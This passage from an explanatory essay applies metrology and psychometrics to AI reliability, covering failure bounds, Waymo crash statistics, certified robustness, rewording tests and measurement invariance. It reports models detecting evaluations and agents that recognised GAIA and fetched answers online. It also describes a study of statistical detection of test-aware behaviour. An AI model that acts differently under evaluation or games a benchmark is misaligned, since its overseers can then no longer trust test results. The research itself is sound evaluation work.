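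Repeating benchmark tasks causes the same problem. If an agent behaves identically each time, running 300 tasks 100 times each gives 30,000 successes but only 300 independent trials, so the bound is 1% instead of 1 in 10,000. For real agents, the bound lies between these two values. Rabanser and colleagues switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice where they could, and attributed the remaining variation to technical causes such as server load. Five runs on one evening when load is low may therefore agree more than five runs spread over a month.

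An update changes the system under test, so a developer that updates a model every month and starts counting afresh each time never accumulates more than a month of evidence. Pooling evidence across updates requires assuming that no update made the model worse. Zeuner and Couvreur (2025), two researchers at Switzerland's metrology institute, warn in *Metrological AI Reliability Verification* that buyers can't assume an AI application will keep its warranted properties after installation. They want users to control for the equivalent of an instrument's drift and to repeat the verification periodically. A user can detect drift in a balance in a few minutes with calibration weights, but detecting a rise in an AI system's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of trials.

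The operational profile is the most serious difficulty for general-purpose systems. Suppose the sorter misjudges 0.5% of dry brackets and 20% of wet ones. Its error probability is about 0.7% if 1% of the brackets are wet, and 2.5% if a leaking roof raises that share to 10%. A factory that knows both error rates and the new share can recalculate the error probability without another test. But it can't do this for conditions it never tested, and an agent on the open web will encounter pages, tools and requests that nobody listed in advance.

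Testing can itself change the profile. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in use. In the Princeton group's tests, agents could tell from the names of stored files that they were working on GAIA, and some went straight to websites that held the answers. The group blocked these routes for the final version. Rao and colleagues recommend measuring systems after deployment as well as before, partly because the actual profile comes from real use.

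### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best example of measuring an AI system's failures in use. Their exposure can be measured in miles, and the rule of three works for miles as well as trials. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which existing fleets would have needed decades or even centuries to drive. They concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

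A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, whose group reworked the problem, objected to treating a car's accident-free miles as the only evidence about it. Engineers take many precautions before a car reaches the road. These justify some confidence in the car, and accident-free miles add to it. This helps, but the contributor accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the earlier confidence.

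Driverless cars have since driven those miles, in commercial service rather than in testing before release. By the end of June 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% below the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 182 crashes, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. If crash rates are constant, a Waymo car has a 99.3% chance of covering 10,000 miles without such a crash, compared with 96.3% for a human driver.

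Rates per mile have a ratio scale, since switching to kilometres multiplies them all by the same number. Waymo advises against using the inverse, miles per crash, because it distorts comparisons. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate if it starts from 250,000, but cuts it by only a quarter if it starts from 750,000.

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than expected at the human rate, a reduction of 95%. This implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The relative uncertainty from three events is the same as for the sorter's three failures, so Waymo's expected number could plausibly be anywhere between 0.6 and 9, which is still far below 58. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to test for a difference in deaths alone.

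Waymo's analysis counts any crash with a given outcome as a failure, regardless of who was at fault. This avoids a legal argument over each crash, but the resulting rate measures involvement in crashes rather than mistakes by the software. The human crash rate is less certain because police records miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Waymo raises the human rate to compensate; without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo says it cannot easily put a confidence interval on the correction, which is one source of uncertainty that driving more miles won't remove.

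The failure rate also depends on the operating profile. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so Waymo weights the human figures by where its own cars drive. It doesn't adjust for time of day, because it lacks hourly mileage data for human drivers. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and the cities have little snow. In its June update, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), Waymo said that its operating environment had "changed substantially" with the addition of airports and Atlanta, while its safety performance had held up. That is good evidence about those changes, but it can't show how the cars would perform in a Chicago winter.

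The 0.67 describes Waymo's whole service over several years, including the remote staff who can advise a car in confusing situations. Waymo pools crashes from successive versions of its software and hardware because splitting them would leave too few events to analyse. Recent versions count for more in the result because the fleet has grown. A passenger would probably rather know the rate for the version now on the road, which is a different measurand with much less data.

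Failure rates for cars can be given per mile, but AI agents have no obvious equivalent unit. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, independently, completes a 100-step task only about 90% of the time, so a failure rate is hard to interpret unless it is specified as per step, per task or per hour. Failures are also recorded less well for AI systems than for self-driving cars. American regulators require companies like Waymo to report even minor crashes, while Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about incidents among the main obstacles to monitoring AI systems in use.

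## Robustness as a quantity defined by its test

A failure probability has a clear meaning once someone has stated an operational profile. Robustness is harder to define because researchers use the word for at least three quantities. The first is the smallest change to an input that alters the system's answer, such as the smallest change to a photograph that switches the bracket sorter's answer from "faulty" to "sound". The second is the system's accuracy under a fixed set of disturbances, such as how many of 1,000 photographs the sorter gets right when noise of a stated strength is added. The third is stability across the conditions the system meets in use, such as how much the sorter's accuracy varies between factories. A sorter can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

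### The smallest change that alters an answer

Write f(x) for the sorter's verdict on a photograph x, and d(x, x′) for the distance between two photographs. The minimal perturbation at x is

r(x) = the minimum of d(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The minimal perturbation is the distance from a photograph to the nearest one that the system classifies differently. Once a distance measure is chosen, the minimal perturbation has a ratio scale, like length. Zero means that the slightest change can alter the classification, and a photograph with twice the minimal perturbation of another tolerates changes twice as large.

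The choice of distance, however, is a convention. Two common choices are the largest change to any one pixel and the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1. Sorter P uses a single pixel, which is 0.5 above the level at which P's verdict would change. Sorter Q averages 100 pixels, and the average is 0.1 above Q's threshold. Changing P's verdict requires darkening its pixel by 0.5, which is 0.5 by either distance. The smallest change that alters Q's verdict darkens all 100 pixels by 0.1, which is 0.1 by largest pixel change but 0.1 × √100, or 1, by Euclidean distance. P is therefore five times as robust as Q by largest pixel change, but only half as robust by Euclidean distance.

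Neither distance corresponds closely to dust or a failing lamp. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a change with a Euclidean distance of 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each, out of 255.

### Bounds from above and below

An attack is a search for an altered photograph that gets a different verdict from the original. If it finds one at distance 0.03, the minimal perturbation is at most 0.03. An attack can only give an upper bound. If it finds nothing, we know only that this particular attack failed, as Cohen and colleagues stress.

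A certificate is a proof that no change smaller than a stated size alters the verdict, so it gives a lower bound on the minimal perturbation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to get one with little computation, by building a network whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate. If that rate is 1, and the score for "sound" leads the score for "faulty" by 0.7, then no change with a Euclidean size below 0.7/√2, or about 0.49, can alter the verdict. The true minimal perturbation may be much larger. Finding it exactly is usually impractical, because complete verification of common networks is NP-complete, and no known method for such problems stays fast in the worst case as they grow.

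A certificate also shows only that a verdict is stable, not that it is correct. A sorter that confidently classifies a cracked bracket as intact can have a large certified radius for that mistake. Researchers therefore usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a system gets right and on which no change within a fixed radius alters the answer. This share lies between the lower bound given by certificates and the upper bound given by attacks.

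### Randomized smoothing

The certificate Brau and colleagues describe needs a specially built network. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, but it certifies a modified version of it. A technician makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and runs the sorter on all of them. The smoothed sorter returns the verdict that the original is most likely to give on such noisy copies. If that verdict has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, Cohen and colleagues proved that no change with a Euclidean size below

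R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed sorter's verdict. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. With only two possible verdicts, the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof considers the worst case. Moving the photograph moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Of all the sorters that could have produced the observed votes, the most fragile has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Even that sorter keeps its majority until the cloud has moved by R, so R is the largest radius anyone can prove from the votes alone.

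For a neural network the technician can't calculate p_A exactly and has to estimate it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies and an error level of 0.001, or 99.9% confidence. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network classifies 9,900 of the 10,000 copies as "sound". The estimate of p_A is 99%, but the lower confidence limit is about 98.7%, so the certified radius is 1.11 instead of 1.16. The confidence applies to each photograph separately, so a test on 10,000 photographs could be expected to include up to about ten false certificates.

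The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same verdict, the lower limit for p_A is 0.001^(1/10,000), or 99.93%, and the radius is 1.60, the largest this test can certify for any sorter, however robust. With 100,000 copies the maximum rises to 1.91. A low certified radius can therefore result from a small number of copies as well as from a fragile system. A factory that wants the benefit of the certificate also has to install the smoothed sorter, which needs many runs for each photograph.

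A certified accuracy means little without its radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 but only 12% at a radius of 3, even after choosing the best noise level for each radius. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, the best network in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at three times that radius.

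### The gap between attacked and certified accuracy

The most common test on CIFAR-10 allows every pixel to change by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. In April 2026, the best model on the public leaderboard RobustBench kept 73.71% accuracy under attack. In the comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), the best certified accuracy is 33 points lower, at 40.39%, from a specialised architecture called SortNet.

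It would be a mistake to read this gap as the uncertainty of a measurement, because the two figures belong to different models. The gaps for single models look quite different:

| Model | Certified accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues' "teacher", trained on attacked images | About 0% | 41.99% |
| Their "student", trained for certification | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| An older verified model on RobustBench | 32.24% | 32.64% |

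The student's robust accuracy on these images lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, an excellent result by the standards of AI testing because the interval is less than one point wide. The teacher's could lie almost anywhere between zero and 42%. Melis and colleagues report its certified accuracy as about zero because their verifier failed to settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. That figure reflects how hard the teacher is to verify and is not evidence that it is fragile.

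Certifiability lowers accuracy. The student gets only 53.69% of unaltered images right, against the teacher's 73.55%. Training against attacks also lowers accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained this way with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the test. A buyer may have to choose between a model whose robustness is well measured and a more accurate one that may or may not be more robust.

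The two bounds enclose a value only if they concern the same model, images, distance measure and radius. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots certified accuracy under Euclidean distance alongside attacked accuracy under the largest pixel change, so its two curves bound different quantities. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) finds gaps of up to 30 points between certified and attacked accuracy, which it attributes to using only 200 noisy copies. Part of the gap arises because attacked accuracy is calculated only over inputs that the system classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy is calculated over all inputs.

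### When someone finds a stronger attack

RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and its maintainers invite researchers to submit better attacks. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, a model called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. A stronger attack cut its score to 73.10%, and it is now second. Its counterpart on the related CIFAR-100 benchmark lost first place in the same way, falling from 44.78% to 42.25%. Other corrections on CIFAR-10 were larger, from 71.28% to 64.20% and from 18.50% to 7.40%. These drops are too large to be sampling error, because a score on 10,000 images has a standard uncertainty of at most half a percentage point.

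The 75.28% was an error only as an estimate of robust accuracy itself, which it overstated by at least 2.18 points. Many readers take it as such an estimate, and Bunzel's paper, from July 2026, still gives 75.28% and calls MeanSparse the most robust model. The figure remains correct as an upper bound on robust accuracy, since anything that is at most 73.10% is also at most 75.28%. It is also correct as accuracy under AutoAttack, and the 73.10% is then the value of a different measurand, accuracy under a different set of attacks.

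RobustBench publishes both figures and ranks models by the lower one, the "best known robust accuracy". This is sensible for a buyer worried about attackers, who won't restrict themselves to AutoAttack. But the best known figure also depends on how hard researchers have tried to break each model, so a model may score too high because nobody has tried other attacks on it. An honest report would give the figure as "at most 73.10%", name the attacks, and add the certified figure if there is one.

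### Five formulas for the same results

A fixed set of disturbances avoids the open-ended search for worse ones. If the test consists of 1,000 photographs with stated noise, finding stronger noise later cannot overturn the result. But each model then has two accuracies, one without the noise and one with it, and it is hard to decide how to use them to measure robustness. For example, model A might fall from 95% to 87% when the noise is added, and model B from 70% to 61%.

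| Formula | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with noise | 87% | 61% | A |
| Points lost | 8 | 9 | A |
| Share of accuracy kept | 91.6% | 87.1% | A |
| Growth in errors | 2.6 times | 1.3 times | B |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.04 | 0.40 | B |

Model A's error rate rises from 5% to 13%, and model B's from 30% to 39%. A's odds of a correct answer fall from 19 to about 6.7, and B's from 2.3 to about 1.6. The table's log-odds figure for each model is the difference between the natural logarithms of its two odds.

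Someone who knew every weight in both models and their answers to every possible photograph would still have to choose a formula. The purpose of the measurement can settle the choice. If each wrong verdict costs the factory the same amount, then points lost gives the extra cost of noise. If the factory has hired just enough inspectors to correct the mistakes on clean photographs, the growth in errors matters more, because A's inspectors would have 2.6 times their normal work. Log-odds appeal to people who accept the Rasch model, where ability and difficulty add on that scale.

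Measuring stability across real conditions also requires someone to decide which conditions count. Suppose a sorter gets 96%, 95%, 95%, 94% and 80% right in five factories, while its rival gets 90% in all of them. The first has a higher average, but the second has a better worst case and no variation. A laboratory could draw factories at random from a stated population and report the spread in accuracy, but five factories would give only a rough estimate.

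### Hardness and octane number

The lack of a uniquely correct formula need not trouble a metrologist. Rockwell hardness, a method-defined measurand, also lacks one, and industry has relied on it for decades. Low, Gettings and colleagues point out in *Rockwell Hardness* that there is no independent way to measure it. A new instrument can't reveal that a block's "true" Rockwell hardness was different all along, whereas a stronger attack can reveal that a model was less robust than it seemed.

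The convention works mostly because it is detailed. NIST's *Standard Reference Material 2811* is a steel test block with a certified hardness. Its certificate specifies a diamond cone, a preliminary force of 98 newtons and a total force of 1,471 newtons. Users have to discard the first indentation, which only seats the block, and NIST recommends at least 3 mm between indentations because the steel around an old one gives a higher reading. Among the sources of uncertainty listed in the certificate, the shape of NIST's own diamond contributes most, at 0.067 hardness points, followed by day-to-day variation at 0.038. Together with the contributions from the machine and the block, these give a standard uncertainty of 0.082, which NIST doubles to state the hardness to within 0.16 points.

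Reference blocks let other laboratories check their machines against NIST's. *Certification Report for SRM 2810a, 2811a, and 2812a* (Ahure Powell, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2026) describes new blocks with hardnesses of about 25, 45 and 63. NIST certified them under an internationally agreed definition of the scale, using force and depth measurements traceable to SI units. The hardness scale is therefore set by convention but based on ordinary physical quantities.

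Octane number, which describes a petrol's resistance to knocking (burning too early in the engine), works similarly. A laboratory runs the petrol in a standard test engine and compares its knocking with that of blends of two pure fuels. Iso-octane has the value 100 and heptane has 0, so a petrol that knocks like a blend with 95% iso-octane has an octane number of 95. The test has two main versions, called "research" and "motor". The motor method uses harsher conditions and usually gives a lower number for the same petrol. Engineers treat the results as two quantities with different names, rather than arguing about which is the real octane number, so a driver only has to know which one the car's manual means.

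Octane number and hardness number also have a stable link to performance in use. Petrol with too low an octane number makes an engine knock. The link is looser for hardness. According to *Standard Test Methods for Rockwell Hardness of Metallic Materials*, the result "may correlate" with properties such as tensile strength and wear resistance, and industry has used the test extensively to accept or reject shipments.

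| Test | Detailed protocol | Shared reference | Link to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell C hardness | Yes | Certified steel blocks | Correlates with strength and wear |
| Octane number | Yes | Blends of two pure fuels | Predicts knocking |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | Yes | Published models, without certified values | Weak |
| A supplier's own noise test | Only if the supplier writes one | None | Unknown until someone checks |

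AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 comes closest to Rockwell hardness, and it has one advantage, since a change of 8 brightness steps is an exact number that needs no calibration. Even so, RobustBench notes that several of its models use a limit of about 7.9 steps instead of 8. Hardness laboratories have dealt with similar small deviations. NIST has described a revision of the related Brinell hardness test that would replace permitted ranges for the test conditions with exact values, to reduce differences between national institutes.

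AutoAttack has a weak link to use. Brau and colleagues observe that changes designed to fool a network rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A high score is therefore some evidence that a sorter will withstand deliberate tampering within the permitted limit, but hardly any that it will withstand dust. A noise test could have a better link to use. To establish it, someone would have to rank many sorters by how well they handle artificial noise, then check whether the ranking stays roughly the same in real factories.

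### Rewording questions for language models

Recent studies have measured how much a language model's performance depends on the wording of a question. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had one language model rewrite benchmark questions and another check that the correct answer stayed the same. They tested eight open-weight models of modest size. One of them, Phi-4, solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording and 99.2% in at least one.

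The 38.2% is less alarming than it looks, because a worst-case figure depends on how many rewordings the tester tries. The study used about 20 per question on average across its benchmarks. If the chances are independent, a model with a 95% chance of answering each of 20 wordings correctly gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. The worst-case figure is therefore compatible with an average accuracy close to the original score.

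Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more correct answers from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more than they lose. Much of this must be arithmetic too, because a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points but can lose 93.4. As with models A and B, the starting level affects the result through the formula.

Thakur and colleagues also tested their method by using different language models to write, check and mark the questions. The average share of problems with a lost answer fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. This drop is much larger than the confidence intervals of about 2 to 4 points that they report, although they describe it as within those intervals. The models' ranking by fragility hardly changed (rank correlation of at least 0.98). On this evidence, the test ranks models consistently but doesn't yet give a reproducible value.

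Some of the apparent sensitivity comes from marking. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that rigid marking schemes often reject correct answers given in an unexpected form, and that variation between prompts fell substantially when a language model did the marking. Marking can't be the whole explanation, since Thakur and colleagues already used a language model that accepts "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer. Memorisation is another possible cause. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two small models lost accuracy on reworded science questions, and considers this consistent with the models having seen the original questions in training. If they had, their original scores were inflated, and the drop partly measures that inflation.

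Wording affects newer models too. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how unusual a model's invented creatures are, tried six wordings of its prompt. Mistral Large 4 shifted most from its score under the original wording, and its average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across the wordings. Each new wording had only ten responses per model, so some of the spread is chance. The highest-scoring wording asks what the creature looks like and how it lives, which is arguably a slightly different task. Every rewording test requires someone to decide which wordings count as the same task before measuring how much the wording matters.

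*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a language model to rewrite 285 prompts once each, kept the 262 rewrites that passed its checks, and rightly claimed robustness only to those, not to arbitrary rewording. To claim more, a tester would need to define a population of wordings, fix the number of draws per question, and decide whether to report the average, the spread or the worst case. The spread could also be included in the uncertainty of an ordinary benchmark score. Defining the population is the hardest part, since language models wrote most of the rewordings in these studies, and real users may phrase things quite differently.

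## Whether a test means the same for different models, languages and dates

Buyers could still compare language models' scores if rewording a question lowered every score by the same three points, but not if it lowered one model's score by three points and another's by ten. Translation, a new answer format or a leaked question can have similarly uneven effects. Comparing scores across groups requires the test to work the same way for each group, a condition called measurement invariance. Examiners check for it when, for example, boys and girls sit the same exam. For AI systems, the groups could be model families, languages or years of release.

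A test means the same for different groups if test-takers with the same level of the attribute it measures have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Two groups may still have different average scores, as long as the whole difference comes from the attribute. William Meredith gave this standard formal definition in 1993, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

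### Same structure, equal loadings, equal intercepts

Psychologists usually test invariance with a factor model, in which each score depends on an attribute that nobody observes directly:

score = intercept + loading × attribute + error

Suppose a laboratory runs noise, fog and dim-light tests on many bracket sorters from two developers, K and L. On the noise test, K's sorters have an expected score of 70 + 8 × robustness, where 70 is the intercept, 8 is the loading and a robustness of 0 is average. L trains its sorters on noisy photographs, so their expected score is 76 + 8 × robustness. L's sorters therefore score 6 points higher on average than equally robust sorters from K, and comparing the two developers' averages would give L credit for training on the kind of noise the test uses. Score gaps between sorters from the same developer can still be compared across developers, because 8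 points correspond to one unit of robustness for both. If L's loading were 4, an 8-point gap between two of L's sorters would represent twice as large a difference in robustness as the same gap between two of K's.

Researchers add the requirements one at a time, and each one licenses more comparisons:

| Requirement | What must match between groups | What one may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure ("configural") | Which tests depend on which attribute | No numbers yet |
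| Equal loadings ("metric") | Points gained per unit of the attribute | How the attribute relates to other variables |
| Equal intercepts ("scalar") | Expected score at attribute zero | The groups' average levels |

At each step the researcher forces the parameters to be equal and checks how much worse the model fits. The usual measure is the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, and a fall of more than 0.01 commonly counts as failure. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of support for military AI in nine countries, gives a typical result. Equal loadings lowered the index by only 0.002, but equal intercepts lowered it by a further 0.015. The researchers could therefore study what correlates with support for military AI in each country, but couldn't rank the countries by their average support. When they modelled support as two attributes instead of one, the second fall shrank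 to 0.009, just within the limit.

So the verdict can depend on how the researcher models the attribute. It also depends on the limit, which is a convention. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) allows the index to fall by up to 0.02 for the loadings, while *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) allows only 0.01. Some results are well within both limits. In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), no step changed the index by more than 0.002 when men were compared with women, or science students with others.

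### Differential item functioning

Test designers also look for the problem one question at a time. A question shows differential item functioning if test-takers from different groups who have the same level of the attribute have different chances of answering it correctly. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces the idea to a 1979 definition of an unbiased question. Thissen points out that it is essentially the same idea as invariance in the factor model, although factor analysts check the loadings or intercepts in blocks.

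In the Rasch model, the log-odds of success equal the system's attribute level minus the question's difficulty. Suppose two systems from different families both have attribute level 1, but a question has difficulty 0 for one family and 1 for the other, perhaps because only one developer's training data covered its format. The first system passes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and the second with probability 50%, a gap of 23 points despite their equal attribute levels. If 30 questions in a test of 100 favour the first family by this much, the expected totals differ by 7 points. If 15 of them favour each family, the expected totals agree, but a tester who uses only some of the questions to save money may pick an unbalanced set.

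No statistical analysis of the answers can show whether the whole test is harder for one family or that family has less of the attribute. The Rasch formula contains only the difference between attribute and difficulty, so if every question were harder by 1 for the second family, the answers would look exactly as if that family had less of the attribute. Testers get round this by assuming that some questions, called anchors, are equally difficult for both families, and measuring the others against them. The method can therefore find questions that are harder or easier for one family, relative to the rest of the test, but not a handicap that affects every question equally.

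Differential functioning does not always mean bias. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls it necessary but not sufficient for bias. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) analysed 42,180 questions from American school tests and found that many of the words associated with differential functioning came from minor topics that the designers had included on purpose. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer who improves a model by 10 points on law while losing 30 points on chemistry gains about 176 correct answers and loses about 91. The law questions may function differently for this model, and whether that is a defect depends on what MMLU is supposed to measure. Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to say that extra training on law raises a model's "general intelligence". It would be reasonable to say that it raises the model's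 knowledge of the subjects MMLU covers, weighted by the number of questions on each.

### How AI tests lose invariance

Training on the test questions is the best-known threat. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* that a scholar and an answer key can both get 100% on an exam, but only the scholar knows the subject. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions and would get 60% of the others right. It scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60, or 68%. In general, its score is 20 plus 0.8 times what it would have scored without memorisation, so memorisation raises the intercept and lowers the loading. Neither comparison in the lower rows of the table is then safe.

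Leaks also make it harder to compare scores from different dates. A model trained before a test was published can't have memorised the questions, but one trained two years later may have been trained on copies of them from dozens of websites. If the later model scores higher, some of the gain may come from the leak. Examiners who want to compare pupils in different years repeat some questions as anchors and keep them secret in the meantime. Anchors taken from a public AI benchmark aren't secret, and they are the questions that have had the longest time to leak.

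Differences in format and tooling can make equally capable models score differently. In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025), about 30% of the answers from the StableLM series didn't follow the instructions in the prompt and counted as void. If such a model gets 60% of its valid answers right and the tester counts void answers as wrong, it scores 42%. A model with the same reasoning ability that always follows the instructions scores 60%. Scores can also differ if one developer reports results with a calculator and another without. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish the answers to individual questions, partly because researchers could then check whether a benchmark measures formatting and contamination instead of the intended capability, which they can't do from a published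 average.

When a test becomes too easy, it distinguishes less well between strong systems. Under the Rasch model, raising the attribute level from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the pass rate on a question of difficulty 0, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3. A straight-line factor model fitted separately to weak and strong systems would therefore give a much smaller loading for the strong ones, even though no question functions differently for them. Item response models allow for this uneven effect, but they can't restore the lost information. The information that one answer gives about the attribute is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so a question that a model passes 98% of the time gives about a thirteenth as much information as one that it passes half the time. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, count poor separation of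 the top models among the reasons to doubt benchmark results.

### Models that recognise a test

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for a statistical way to catch models that behave differently when they detect a test. They collected 192 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks and estimated each question's difficulty, counting safe answers as correct. They then checked for improbable patterns of answers, as examiners do to detect cheating. A model has such a pattern if it gives unsafe answers to easy questions and safe answers to hard ones, even if its total score looks normal.

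To test the method, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models in the prompt that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every question, and others received it selectively, only for their weakest category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. The method caught at least 80% of the selective cases at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. A flag is useful for deciding which models to examine again, but it is weak evidence against any one of them. If 10 of 200 models behaved selectively, the method would flag about 8 of those and 19 of the other 190.

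If a model recognises a test and answers every question more cautiously, its answers show the same pattern as a safer model's. To detect this, an auditor needs the model's earlier results, and these don't help if the model recognised those tests too. If all models behave better under test, the difficulty estimates contain the same distortion, so an auditor cannot detect it from the answers. This is the whole-test handicap again, with "tested" and "in use" as the two groups.

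Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also use stored answers as fingerprints to check whether a company that offers a model over the internet has replaced it under the same name. Such replacements are a more ordinary problem for comparisons between dates, because two scores recorded under one name may belong to different models.

### What studies of languages and families have found

Few researchers have tested invariance with AI systems as the test-takers. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) believe that their paper, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, is the first systematic study of translated benchmarks. They gave school mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 models, and MMLU questions in seven languages to 103 models. All the models were fairly small, with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

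Dhar and colleagues used the Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty in each language. They used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors, then tested whether the other questions became harder or easier relative to English. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics questions and 31.8% of the MMLU questions shifted significantly. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%. The shifts averaged 1.14 units in size in mathematics and 1.50 on MMLU, more than in the worked example with 73% and 50%. With about 100 models, the difference between two estimates of a medium question's difficulty has a standard error of only about 0.3, so shifts this large are mostly real.

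It is less certain that the differences between languages are all shifts in difficulty. The Rasch model assumes equal slopes, which correspond to equal loadings in factor analysis. When Dhar and colleagues let the slopes vary, they found moderate agreement between languages on which questions were difficult, but hardly any on which had steep slopes. Equal slopes are required before equal difficulties, so a strict psychometrician would not have gone on to compare difficulties. Dhar and colleagues couldn't test the slopes question by question because they had no questions with stable slopes to use as anchors.

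The ranking of the models changed much less between languages. Dhar and colleagues selected half of the questions by their difficulty in one language, ranked the models on them, and compared this ranking with the one from the full test in another language. The median rank correlation was 0.95 in mathematics and 0.88 on MMLU. A company choosing among several models for Swahili speakers can therefore learn something from English results, but it shouldn't interpret the difference between a model's English and Swahili scores as a loss of mathematical ability.

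In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) used published answers to five benchmarks to look for differences between five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi). From each benchmark, they selected the half of the questions on which the families differed least after adjusting for capability. They weighted these questions so that each topic and difficulty level kept its original share, then rescored models on only those questions. To avoid choosing questions that happened to suit the models being rescored, they selected questions using models from half of the uploaders and rescored models from the other half.

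The overall rankings barely moved, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. But the order of close competitors often changed. Zheng and Yang looked at pairs from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point, and compared the reversals with those in random selections of equal length:

| Benchmark | Reversed on low-difference questions | Reversed on random questions |
|---|---|---|
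| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, a one-point lead over a model from another family predicts the two models' order on the selected questions about as well as chance. On WinoGrande, the selection showed no effect beyond that of using fewer questions. On the other four benchmarks, part of the effect is unrelated to families, because close pairs within a family also reversed order about 10 percentage points more often than they did in random selections of questions. Comparisons by two language models showed no reliable difference in content between the affected questions and similar ones. Zheng and Yang found no family that benefited on every benchmark. They do not regard the selected questions as a better test, because the selection may have removed some real differences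 in capability along with the artefacts.

*RankLLM* (2026) is compatible with this result, although it found only 246 family blind spots among 35,550 questions (0.69%) in a pool of 30 models. It counted a question as a blind spot only if a single family accounted for more than 90% of the weighted failures. A question that one family passes 73% of the time and another 50% would fall far short of that threshold.

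### Whether methods for human populations carry over

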